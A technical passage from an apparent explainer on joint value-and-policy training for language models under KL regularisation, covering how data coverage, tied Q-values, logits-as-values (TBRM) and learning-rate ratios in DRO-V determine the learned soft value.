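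### How the data distribution changes the fit

With on-policy data, $\mu = \pi$, the first KL term is zero and

$$V^{\pi} = V^* - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

This is the on-policy soft value, so a value network that follows an improving policy approaches $V^*$ from below.

If the responses come from the optimal policy instead, $\mu = \pi^*$, the second KL term is zero and

$$V^{\pi} = V^* + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi),$$

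which is never below $V^*$. A log of answers from a much better model may come close to this case.

At the start of training, $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the log-ratio is zero and the fitted value is the mean reward in the data. With fresh samples, $\mu = \pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the fitted value is the reference policy's mean reward, which is 0.5 in the three-response example, where $V^* = 0.620$. With logged responses, the fitted value is 0.1 if a tenth of them are successes and 0.9 if nine tenths are. At 62% successes it equals $V^*$ even though the policy is still $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because the policy's log errors on correct and wrong answers average to zero over the data.

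The next table adds policies from later in training. They all keep the reference policy's odds between the two wrong responses, so only the share of correct answers matters.

| Policy's success rate | Fitted value, 10% of data correct | 50% of data correct | 90% of data correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 (reference) | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 0.731 (optimal) | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 0.900 (pushed too far) | 1.490 | 1.011 | 0.532 |

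Adding correct answers to the data raises the fitted value for the reference policy and lowers it for a policy that has gone too far. The mix of data stops mattering only at the optimum. This suggests a partial check, which is to refit the value with different weights on the same responses. If a prompt's fitted value changes, the policy is still wrong on those responses. If it doesn't change, the policy has the right odds between them, but the fitted value could still be anything when other responses are missing.

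The middle column covers offline data from the reference policy. The fitted value there equals the mean reward plus $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, so it starts at the mean reward and rises as the policy moves away from the reference. *Beyond Normalization* explains how PACED-RL uses this relation to get a success rate from its learned log-partition, with the previous version of the policy as the reference.

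### Training a policy against a wrong value

An error in the value also affects the policy. Suppose the value is fixed at some wrong $V$ and the policy minimises the loss. Setting every residual to zero would require probabilities that sum to $e^{(V^* - V)/\tau}$, which is 1 only if $V = V^*$. Some residual must therefore remain, and Proposition 1 of Richemond and colleagues describes how it is spread over the responses.

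For one prompt, add $\lambda\left(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\right)$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier that enforces the sum. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

$$-\tau\, \frac{\mu(y)\, \delta(y)}{\pi(y)} + \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu(y)\, \delta(y) = \frac{\lambda}{\tau}\, \pi(y).$$

Now sum over responses. The right side becomes $\lambda/\tau$, and the left side becomes the average residual on the data, which is $V^{\pi} - V$. Writing $\pi_V$ for the policy that solves these equations,

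$$\delta(y) = \frac{\pi_V(y)}{\mu(y)}\left(V^{\pi_V} - V\right),$$

and inserting the definition of the residual gives

$$\pi_V(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[r(y) - \frac{\pi_V(y)}{\mu(y)}\left(V^{\pi_V} - V\right)\right]\right).$$

The policy appears on both sides, so this equation defines it only implicitly. A wrong value acts like a change to the reward. If $V$ is too high, $V^{\pi_V} - V$ is negative and every response receives a bonus. The bonus is largest for responses that are much more common under the policy than in the data. A bonus that was equal for all responses would cancel in the normalisation, but these bonuses are unequal, so they distort the policy.

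The earlier bound on this distortion follows from comparing $\pi_V$ with $\pi^*$:

$$\tau \log \frac{\pi_V(y)}{\pi^*(y)} = \left(V^* - V^{\pi_V}\right) + \left(V^{\pi_V} - V\right)\left(1 - \frac{\pi_V(y)}{\mu(y)}\right).$$

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute value of the last term over all responses. The first term is the same for every response. If its absolute value exceeded $\varepsilon$, one policy would give every response more probability than the other, which is impossible because each policy's probabilities sum to one. Both terms are therefore at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, so $|\log(\pi_V/\pi^*)|$ is at most $2\varepsilon/\tau$.

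On-policy data are an exception. When the data distribution $\mu$ equals the fitted policy $\pi_V$, $\pi_V/\mu = 1$ for every response, so $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\pi_V = \pi^*$, however wrong the value is. On-policy data change with the policy, and for a fixed $V$ the two can match only at $\pi^*$.

Solving the equations for the running example shows how much the source of the data affects the fitted policy. The table gives the policy's success rate, which would be 0.731 at the optimum.

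| Fixed value | 50% of data correct | 80% of data correct | On-policy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 0.620 (true) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The same wrong value of 1.5 raises the policy's probability of a correct answer far above the optimum on one dataset and lowers it below the reference policy's 50% on the other. In the second dataset, most answers are correct, and training lowers their probability the most.

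On-policy, a wrong value can still add noise. In the earlier example of a policy with two adjustable scores, the average push on the "correct" score starts at 0.25 for any value. The push from a single sampled response has a standard deviation of 0.06 if $V = V^* = 0.620$, and of 0.5 if $V = 1.5$, so $V = 1.5$ requires about 70 times as many samples to estimate the average equally precisely. The standard deviation is zero at $V = 0.5$, the mean reward, which is the value the network fits on-policy. At this point in training, a network that has learned the mean reward therefore gives the policy a less noisy signal than one that has learned $V^*$.

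Many systems train on slightly outdated samples, so the exception holds only approximately. A small temperature also weakens the guarantee. For example, if $V^{\pi_V} - V$ is 1 and $\pi_V$ differs from $\mu$ by at most 5% on any response, the bound at $\tau = 0.1$ still allows a response's probability to be wrong by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

### A deliberately wrong value

The Kimi method, which replaces $\tau \log Z$ with the mean reward, is a practical case of a fixed wrong value. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, work out which policy it produces. The previous version of the policy is both the reference and the source of the data, so $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $u = \pi_V/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $c = V^{\pi_V} - V$, the condition from Proposition 1 becomes

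$$r - V - \tau \log u = c\,u.$$

Xu and colleagues reach an equivalent equation independently and solve it with the Lambert W function, the inverse of $w e^w$. They also prove that the resulting policy is the exact optimum of a different objective. In the notation used here, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{c}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

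where $\chi^2$ is the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)^2$ over responses from the reference policy. The mean reward is lower than $V^*$ unless all responses score the same, so $c$ is positive and the error acts as an extra penalty on large changes in probability. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate $p$, $c$ approaches $p(1-p)$ as $\tau$ shrinks. The extra penalty therefore remains when the KL penalty has almost gone.

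For a prompt with a 10% success rate and $\tau = 0.1$, the mean reward is 0.1 and the soft value is 0.77. One exact update would raise the success rate above 99.9%. Solving the equation with the mean reward in place of the soft value raises it only to 75%. Xu and colleagues argue that this smaller update helps when only a few responses per prompt are available, because estimates of $\log Z$ are then unstable at small $\tau$. In their experiments on maths problems, the method was more stable and scored higher than GRPO, a common method that compares each response's reward with its group's average. But the two methods differ in more than the value, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra penalty.

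### A small residual with a large value error

Developers can see the loss during training, and it is tempting to use it as a measure of the value's accuracy. Written in terms of the optimum, the residual is

$$\delta = (V^* - V) + \tau(\log \pi^* - \log \pi),$$

so an error in the value and an error in the policy can cancel. Once the value has reached its fitted value, the remaining loss is half the variance of $\tau(\log \pi^* - \log \pi)$ on the data, whereas the value's error is the mean of the same quantity. A low variance on the sampled responses doesn't rule out a large mean. In the earlier example with one rare response, a value 0.38 too high had a loss of only 0.0014.

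Reinforcement learning has a well-studied version of this problem. In tasks with many steps, a value function $Q(s,a)$ predicts the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with each later step counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The Bellman equation requires $Q(s,a)$ to equal the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value at the next step. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides, and the value error is the difference between the prediction and the true value. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto et al., 2022) shows that the Bellman error is a poor guide to the value error. If every prediction is too high by 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the Bellman error is only 0.01, because the left side is too high by 1 and the right side by 0.99. With the same $\gamma$, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average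 value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

They tested this on five simulated robot tasks, where they could estimate true values by running the policy. One method minimised the Bellman error directly, adjusting both sides of the equation. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, adjusted only the prediction and held the next step's value fixed for a while as a target. The data came either from the policy under evaluation or from increasingly noisy versions of it. These are the results for the humanoid robot, with the value error as a fraction of the average true value:

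| Method | Data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct minimisation | On-policy | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Direct minimisation | Noisiest | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | On-policy | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Noisiest | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisiest data, direct minimisation had a far smaller Bellman error but about six times the value error. The off-policy data lacked transitions that the evaluated policy would encounter, and Fujimoto and colleagues prove that infinitely many wrong value functions can then satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the data. The squared residual has the same problem when responses are missing. With on-policy data, Fujimoto and colleagues found that Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated among functions trained by the same method. A falling loss within one on-policy run is therefore better evidence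 about value error than a comparison of losses between methods.

The analogy is limited because the experiments evaluated a fixed policy, while the squared residual also trains the policy, whose log-ratio can change to mask an error in the value. The Bellman error also has a defect when a network cannot distinguish some states. Two environments can then produce identical data but have different Bellman errors, and even different values that minimise them, so no amount of data can determine which value to choose. The squared residual on whole responses avoids this defect. It uses only the prompt, the response, its reward and two known probabilities, so the distribution of the data fully determines the loss and its minimisers.

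The level of that loss is still hard to interpret when rewards are noisy. With one rating per response, a loss of 0.1 might be all noise or all error.

A guarantee does exist for the largest residual. *Generative Flow Networks* bounds the error of a learned log-partition by the maximum residual over all complete trajectories. For responses to a prompt, this becomes

$$|V - V^*| \leq \max_y |\delta(y)|.$$

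Again, each policy's probabilities sum to one, so $\log \pi^* - \log \pi$ cannot be positive for every response or negative for every one. Some residual must therefore be at least as large in magnitude as the value's error. But the largest residual is taken over all responses, including those nobody has sampled. In the example with the rare response, it is $-1.67$ and occurs on that response, which a sample could easily miss.

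### Comparing a learned value with a sampled one

The direct test is to estimate $V^*$ from its definition, using responses sampled from the reference policy, and compare the estimate with the network's output. A limited search found no published comparison of this kind for a value network trained jointly with a language model's policy.

The evidence is indirect. Richemond and colleagues evaluate DRO-V, their version of DRO with a learned value, by how often a judge prefers its answers. *Beyond Normalization* compares its learned estimates with observed success rates, which tests how well they fit the data more than how close they are to $V^*$. *Generative Flow Networks* notes that a learned $Z$ alone has been an unreliable estimate of the partition function, which matters when researchers use it to compare statistical models.

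Good final scores don't show that the value network learned the true soft value, especially when training is close to on-policy and an error in the value mainly adds noise. Liu and colleagues replaced FlowRL's learned log-partition with random numbers and found that the policy was no less accurate. This suggests that the policy didn't need an accurate value, but the experiment didn't measure how accurate the learned value was.

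For rewards of 0 and 1, the direct test means estimating the reference policy's success rate, which takes few responses for prompts of moderate difficulty. At a true rate of 50% and $\tau = 0.1$, 100 responses give $V^*$ with a standard error of about 0.01. But for a hard prompt with a success rate of 0.1%, 100 responses will contain no success about nine times in ten, and the estimate will then be 0 when the true soft value is 0.31.

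Samples from the trained policy can help there, because for any policy with coverage

$$V^* = \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[e^{g(x,y)/\tau}\right].$$

If the policy is nearly optimal, $g$ is almost the same for every response and a few samples are enough. If it is far from optimal, a handful of rare responses can dominate the average. The exponential is necessary because the plain average of $g$ over the same samples estimates the on-policy soft value. Liu and colleagues' batch estimate of $\log Z$ is this plain average divided by $\tau$. Comparing a learned value with their estimate therefore tests whether it follows the current policy, and a value that passes could still be well below $V^*$.

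## Path consistency learning: two networks or one set of Q-values

Before the joint squared error was used for language models, Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) introduced it as path consistency learning (PCL) in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on small algorithmic tasks. They also tried computing both the policy and the value $V$ from a single network's Q-values. This may still leave $V$ undetermined, because the data may never determine some of those Q-values.

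### The condition along a path

PCL treats a task as a series of steps. In state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to the next state $s'$. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token.

Nachum and colleagues add a bonus for the policy's entropy instead of a penalty for leaving a reference policy. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a successor, Trust-PCL, which uses relative entropy (another name for KL divergence) and keeps the same kind of condition. With a reference policy, the condition for one step is

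$$V^*(s) - \gamma V^*(s') = r(s,a) - \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Adding up $d$ consecutive steps, each discounted by its position, cancels all the values in between:

$$V^*(s_0) - \gamma^d V^*(s_d) = \sum_{j=0}^{d-1} \gamma^j \left[r(s_j,a_j) - \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(a_j \mid s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid s_j)}\right].$$

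This holds for any sequence of actions, including bad ones, so PCL can train on whole stretches of old data without correcting for the policy that produced them. Ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the best total reward attainable after each action, has no such multi-step condition, because once the agent has taken a poor action, the rewards that follow no longer add up to the best attainable total.

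Let $C$ be the right side minus the left, with trainable networks $\pi_\theta$ and $V_\phi$ in place of the optimal pair. PCL minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}C^2$ over many paths, with the updates

$$\Delta\theta = \eta_\pi\, C \sum_{j=0}^{d-1} \gamma^j\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j), \qquad \Delta\phi = \eta_v\, C \left(\nabla V_\phi(s_0) - \gamma^d\, \nabla V_\phi(s_d)\right).$$

The learning rate $\eta_\pi$ absorbs the factor $\tau$. The value update adjusts the prediction at both ends of the path, so PCL is one of the direct minimisation methods that Fujimoto and colleagues found unreliable on off-policy data. When transitions are random, such methods also have a biased loss because they square the residual of a single sampled path. This bias doesn't arise in text generation, because choosing a given token in a given state always leads to the same next state.

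When the path is a complete response, $C$ is the residual $\delta$ from the earlier sections, provided that $\gamma = 1$, the whole response gets one reward, and the value after the last token is zero. DRO's loss is therefore PCL's loss on the longest possible path.

Shorter paths constrain the level of the value less. With $\gamma = 1$, adding the same amount to $V$ at every unfinished state doesn't change the consistency error on a path that stops before the episode ends, because the values at the path's first and last states shift together. The offset changes the error only on paths that reach the end. In one of the paper's tasks, episodes have 20 steps and paths have 3, so each episode contains 18 paths and only one of them reaches the end. The correct level has to spread backwards from that path through the overlapping ones.

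Nachum and colleagues prove that a policy and a value function are optimal if they satisfy the one-step condition for *every* state and action, which is the same coverage requirement as before, applied to each token.

### Computing both from Q-values

The variant called Unified PCL trains one network to output a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action. With a reference policy included, the value and the policy follow from

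$$V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\tau}.$$

With one set of Q-values, the value $V$ is their log-sum-exp and the policy is their softmax, so $V$ normalises the policy by construction.

For a prompt whose whole response counts as one action, the formulas give $\tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = Q - V$. The residual becomes

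$$\delta = r - V - (Q - V) = r - Q.$$

The joint loss is now ordinary regression of Q-values on rewards. It determines $Q$ only for the responses in the data, but the sum that defines $V$ also includes the other responses. In the three-response example, suppose again that only the first response is in the data. Its Q-value converges to 1, and every row below has zero loss.

| Q-value of both unseen responses | $V$ | Probability of the rewarded response |
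|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0.307 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.620 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 2.49 | 2 | 0.184 |

These are the same solutions that two separate networks have, because a single set of Q-values, $Q = V + \tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, can represent any value $V$ and policy $\pi$.

It does affect which solution training finds. If all three Q-values start at 0 and can move separately, gradient descent raises the first to 1 and leaves the others at 0. The resulting value is 0.620, which is correct only because the unseen responses happen to have a true reward of 0. Starting the Q-values at 0.5 would have given 0.781. In a real network, the Q-values of unseen responses also move during training, because they share parameters with the Q-values of responses in the data.

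Tying also changes how an update divides between value and policy. A small increase $\varepsilon$ in $Q(a)$ raises $V$ by $\pi(a)\,\varepsilon$ and $\tau \log \pi(a)$ by $(1 - \pi(a))\,\varepsilon$. Almost all of the change therefore goes into the value for a token with probability 0.99, and into the policy for a complete response with a tiny probability. So with free Q-values for whole responses, a single rating per prompt mostly changes the policy, whereas a separate value network could memorise the rating.

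### How the two variants compared

Nachum and colleagues ran both variants on an artificial decision tree and seven algorithmic tasks. The tree has two branches at each node and a depth of 20, and its random rewards are scaled so that the best route earns 20. On this tree, the separate version has three parameters per node, two scores for the policy and one value, while the unified version has two Q-values. The unified version needs one fewer parameter because adding the same constant to both policy scores doesn't change the softmax.

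In the algorithmic tasks, an agent reads characters from a grid and earns a reward for each correct character it writes. Six of the tasks were copying, reversing, removing duplicates, copying three times with the middle copy reversed, adding two numbers in base 3, and adding three numbers in base 3. The seventh was the two-number addition without the gradual increase in difficulty used in the other six. The agent was a recurrent network with 128 hidden units, trained on batches of 400 with paths of 10 steps. After searching over settings, the researchers ran each method five times per task, and ten times on the tree.

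The unified variant did slightly worse on the simpler tasks and as well or better on the harder ones. The paper reports this comparison only as learning curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. PCL with two separate networks matched or beat two standard methods, A3C and a form of deep Q-learning.

These experiments are weak evidence about the learned value's accuracy, because the curves show reward. The tree has about a million leaves, few enough to compute $V^*$ exactly by working back from the end, but the comparison doesn't include the learned value's error. Even with a single network, Nachum and colleagues found it useful to apply different learning rates to the parts of the update that come through $V$ and through $\pi$, and this detail carried over to later work. In their hyperparameter searches, the value's rate was never higher than the policy's.

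### The same ambiguity in duelling networks

Researchers on game-playing agents had met a related problem earlier. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split a Q-network into two output streams. One estimates the value of the state and the other the *advantage* $A(s,a)$ of each action, meaning how much better it is than the state's value. The network then adds them:

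$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a).$$

Knowing $Q$ exactly doesn't determine $V$ and $A$, because adding a constant to $V$ and subtracting it from every $A$ leaves their sum unchanged. Wang and colleagues report that the plain sum also worked poorly in practice. They considered subtracting either the maximum or the mean of the advantages from each advantage, and chose the mean because it made training more stable. They acknowledge that this makes $V$ and $A$ differ from their true values by a constant. This doesn't affect an agent that picks the action with the highest $Q$.

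A policy's normalisation does the job of such a constraint. The advantage in the squared residual is $A = \tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the probabilities sum to one exactly when

$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{A(s,a)/\tau}\right] = 0.$$

This softens the requirement that the largest advantage be zero, and approaches that requirement as $\tau$ shrinks. For the three-response example with Q-values $(1, 0, 0)$, the maximum constraint gives $V = 1$, the mean constraint gives $V = 1/3$, and normalisation gives $V = 0.620$, which is the soft value at $\tau = 1$.

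All three constraints specify how to split a known $Q$, but none supplies Q-values for actions missing from the data. A duelling network and a normalised policy still share this weakness, because the maximum, the mean and the log-sum-exp are all taken over every action.

### A policy gradient and a value fit in one loss

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, worked out what a gradient step on the tied loss does to each part. For a single-step problem, substitute $Q = V + \tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ into $\tfrac{1}{2}(Q - r)^2$. The gradient is the average of

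$$-\delta\left(\tau\, \nabla \log \pi + \nabla V\right).$$

Now let the current policy supply the data. In the first term $V$ averages out, leaving the gradient of the original objective $J$. In the second, the average residual is $J(\pi) - V$. Together, with the sampled responses held fixed,

$$\nabla\, \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[(Q - r)^2\right] = -\tau\, \nabla J(\pi) + \left(V - J(\pi)\right) \nabla V.$$

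One part improves the policy, and the other fits the value to $J(\pi)$, the on-policy soft value. Schulman and colleagues prove that the same split holds for multi-step tasks.

Nachum and colleagues argue that PCL, unlike actor-critic methods, does not need a value network that keeps up with the changing policy. This is true of the solution, but during on-policy training on complete episodes the value update still pulls $V$ towards $J(\pi)$.

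Only the policy term in the formula is multiplied by $\tau$, so the value term has a weight of $1/\tau$ relative to it. At $\tau = 0.01$, the usual setting for the Atari games in their experiments, that weight is 100, compared with 0.5 in a well-tuned actor-critic method. They found that a weight of 100 made training unstable for both soft Q-learning and the actor-critic method. After they rescaled the two terms to the usual weights, the two methods had almost identical learning curves in most games. Their policy and value shared all but the last layers, so an oversized value gradient also changed features that the policy used.

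### Language-model logits as Q-values

A language model already outputs one number per possible next token, its *logits*, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, read these logits as Q-values and train the model without a separate value network. In their method, TBRM, the logits stand for soft Q-values in units of $\tau$, with the reference policy's log-probability included as part of the reward. The value is then $\tau$ times

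$$\ell(s) = \log \sum_a e^{\text{logit}(s,a)}.$$

Adding the same amount to every logit at one position does not change the softmax probabilities. Ordinary pretraining trains only those probabilities, so it leaves the overall level of the logits arbitrary. If the logits are used as Q-values, however, that level must be correct because it determines the value.

TBRM trains it at one position only. The method adds up the one-step residuals over the whole response and squares the sum, so the intermediate values cancel as they do in PCL:

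$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TBRM}} = \left(\ell(x) - \frac{r(x,y)}{\tau} + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{\tau^2}, \qquad V(x) = \tau\, \ell(x).$$

The loss trains the level of the logits only at the first token of the response. All later logits enter through $\log \pi$, where their level cancels, so they can rank the next tokens at a given position but cannot compare the values of two partial answers. A search needs that comparison, and OREO makes it possible by training a value at every token. Squaring each one-step residual separately would also train the level at every position, but Yuan and colleagues avoid this because a single reward at the end provides little training signal for individual tokens.

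Adding $k$ to all the logits at the first token also raises $V$ by $\tau k$ without changing any probability, to the extent that the output layer can represent such a shift. TBRM therefore has the same loss as DRO up to the factor $\tau^2$, but its value comes from the policy's own network. It also has the same zero-loss solutions as DRO when responses are missing.

The required level can be far from anything pretraining would produce. Yuan and colleagues set $\tau = 0.002$. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a prompt that the reference policy solves half the time needs

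$$\ell(x) = \log\left(0.5 + 0.5\, e^{500}\right) \approx 499.3,$$

while a prompt it can never solve needs 0. If $\ell$ started at 20, for example, that would correspond to a value of 0.04. Measuring in units of $\tau$ does remove the imbalance that Schulman and colleagues found, since the policy and value terms then have equal weight, but it gives the value much further to travel.

### What the theory and the experiments establish

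Yuan and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best regularised reward. Up to logarithmic factors, it is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{H\, C_{\text{conc}} \left(\tau^2 \varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \frac{H^2 \dim(\Theta)}{N}\right)}.$$

Here $H$ is the response length, $N$ the number of responses in the data, $\dim(\Theta)$ the number of parameters, and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. The bound assumes that some setting of the parameters gives exactly the optimal Q-values. The coefficient $C_{\text{conc}}$ measures coverage and equals one plus the largest $\chi^2$ divergence, over all steps and all policies in the class, between the state-action pairs the policy visits and those in the data.

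The proof also implies a bound on the average error in the value, though the paper doesn't point this out. An intermediate step bounds the average residual under both $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$ by some $\varepsilon$. Averaged over prompts, the residual under $\hat\pi$ is $J(\hat\pi) - V$, so $V$ exceeds $V^*$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Under $\pi^*$ it is $V^* - V$ plus a KL term that cannot be negative, so $V$ falls below $V^*$ by at most $\varepsilon$. With good coverage and enough data, the average learned value is therefore close to the average soft value, but errors on individual prompts could still cancel in the average.

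The conditions are hard to meet for language models. Yuan and colleagues emphasise that the coefficient compares distributions step by step, which in many environments is a much weaker requirement than comparing whole trajectories. Text generation loses this advantage because the state before the last token already contains everything written so far. If one plus the $\chi^2$ divergence is 1.01 at each token, it is about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. The dimension term is also huge for a model with billions of parameters, so the bound describes how the error scales but can't be used to guarantee that a particular model is accurate.

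The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and about 17,400 maths problems with integer answers. Each training step used 128 prompts, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Yuan and colleagues compared their method with GRPO and PPO, a widely used method that trains a separate value network and limits how far each update can move the policy. The table averages the accuracies they report on six maths benchmarks.

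| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

TBRM led by about one percentage point in each matched comparison. With one response per prompt on the larger model, it also used a third less GPU memory than PPO and ran 1.3 times as fast. Good results on these problems evidently did not require a separate value network.

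The experiments don't show whether the first-token logits came close to the soft value, because they tracked accuracy, reward, response length and compute use but not the level of the logits. All training batches came from the current policy, so the experiments also didn't test the off-policy case, where the method should in theory help most.

With several responses per prompt, one can subtract from each residual the average residual of the other responses to the same prompt, which reduces noise from differences in difficulty. $V$ cancels in the subtraction, so the squared differences train only the policy. If the loss weights these by $\alpha$ and the plain squared residuals by $1 - \alpha$, the optimal policy and value still minimise it, but the value learns only from the plain residuals, which weakens its training further. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the value's gradient is a tenth of its size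 under the plain loss, and the level of the logits can lag far behind a policy that is improving well.

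## DRO-V: separate networks, shared networks and learning rates

Reading the value from the policy's own logits avoids training a second network, but the value can then lag behind the policy. DRO-V, the version of DRO with a learned value, trains two full networks instead. When the data leave the value undetermined, the relative learning speeds of the two networks determine how much of each rating goes into the value. Sharing layers between the networks can change that split, and can even make a rewarded response less likely.

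### The two updates

At each step of DRO-V, Richemond and colleagues draw a batch of logged responses and compute one gradient for the value's parameters $\varphi$ and another for the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\varphi \mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \delta_i\, \nabla V_\varphi(x_i),$$

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\tau \sum_i \left[\bigl(r_i - V_\varphi(x_i)\bigr)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) - \frac{\tau}{2}\, \nabla \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)}\right)^2\right].$$

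A positive residual raises the value. In the policy's gradient, the first term raises the probability of responses whose reward exceeds the value, and the second pulls each log-ratio towards zero. The terms in the bracket sum to $\delta_i \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, so the same residual scales the updates to both networks.

The pull-back term is a squared penalty, whereas most reinforcement-learning methods for language models use a KL penalty. When the current policy generates the responses, the two penalties have the same average gradient. With logged data they differ. The squared penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, so it doesn't penalise probability that drifts to other responses. A KL penalty does penalise this drift, because it averages over the policy's own responses.

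In practice, Richemond and colleagues multiply the policy's update by $1/\tau$. They found that this worked better, and they suggest that the joint loss may be ill-conditioned, meaning much more sensitive to one network's parameters than to the other's, so that no single learning rate suits both. None of their published ablations compares training with and without the factor, and the factor has no effect at their default $\tau = 1$.

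The pseudocode also omits the $\tau$ in the pull-back term, which again makes no difference at $\tau = 1$. At any other temperature, the pseudocode as printed would give the two networks conflicting targets. On a single logged response, both updates could then be zero only when $V = r$ and the policy is unchanged.

Richemond and colleagues note that, because of the uniqueness theorem, training does not need to enforce the link between policy and value, since optimising the two independently leads to the right pair. This holds under coverage. When the data contain fewer responses than coverage requires, many pairs have zero loss, and the updates determine which one training reaches.

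### How an update divides the residual

Take a prompt with one logged response. The following is a calculation, not a result from the DRO paper. It uses plain gradient descent and linearises both networks, meaning that it treats $\nabla V$ and $\nabla \log \pi$ as constant throughout training. With learning rates $\eta_V$ and $\eta_\pi$, define

$$k_V = \eta_V \lVert \nabla V \rVert^2, \qquad k_\pi = \eta_\pi \lVert \nabla \log \pi \rVert^2.$$

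One step on $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$ then changes the two parts of the residual by

$$\Delta V = k_V\, \delta, \qquad \Delta(\tau \log \pi) = \tau^2 k_\pi\, \delta.$$

Both changes shrink the residual, and they keep the same proportions at every step. The value therefore takes up a fixed share of the initial residual. If the policy starts at the reference and the value at $V_0$, training ends at

$$V = V_0 + \frac{k_V}{k_V + \tau^2 k_\pi}\,(r - V_0).$$

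With $r = 1$, $V_0 = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, training with a ratio $k_V : k_\pi$ of 1:1 ends at $V = 0.5$ and makes the response 1.65 times as likely. With a ratio of 9:1, training ends at $V = 0.9$ and makes the response only 1.11 times as likely. Both outcomes have zero loss. The formula does not include the soft value. In the three-response example, a ratio of about 1.63:1 would happen to give the true value of 0.620, but changing the rewards of the two unseen responses would change the true value and not the training result.

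A low temperature increases the value's share. With equal $k$'s and $\tau = 0.1$, that share is 99%, so the value nearly memorises the rating and the response becomes 1.10 times as likely. Multiplying the policy's update by $1/\tau$ replaces $\tau^2 k_\pi$ with $\tau k_\pi$. The value's share then falls to 91%, and the response becomes 2.48 times as likely. With plain gradient descent, this factor reduces the imbalance between the networks but doesn't remove it.

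Richemond and colleagues used AdaFactor, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Suppose, as an idealisation, that every parameter then takes a step of the same length. The factor $\tau$ in the policy's gradient cancels, and the changes in value and policy reduce the residual in the ratio $a_V : \tau a_\pi$, where each $a$ is a learning rate times the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient. Multiplying the policy's learning rate by $1/\tau$ changes this ratio to $a_V : a_\pi$, which no longer depends on the temperature. Multiplying the gradient by $1/\tau$ before AdaFactor's division would have almost no effect. Richemond and colleagues describe their factor of $1/\tau$ as a rescaling of the policy's learning rate, which may be why it worked.

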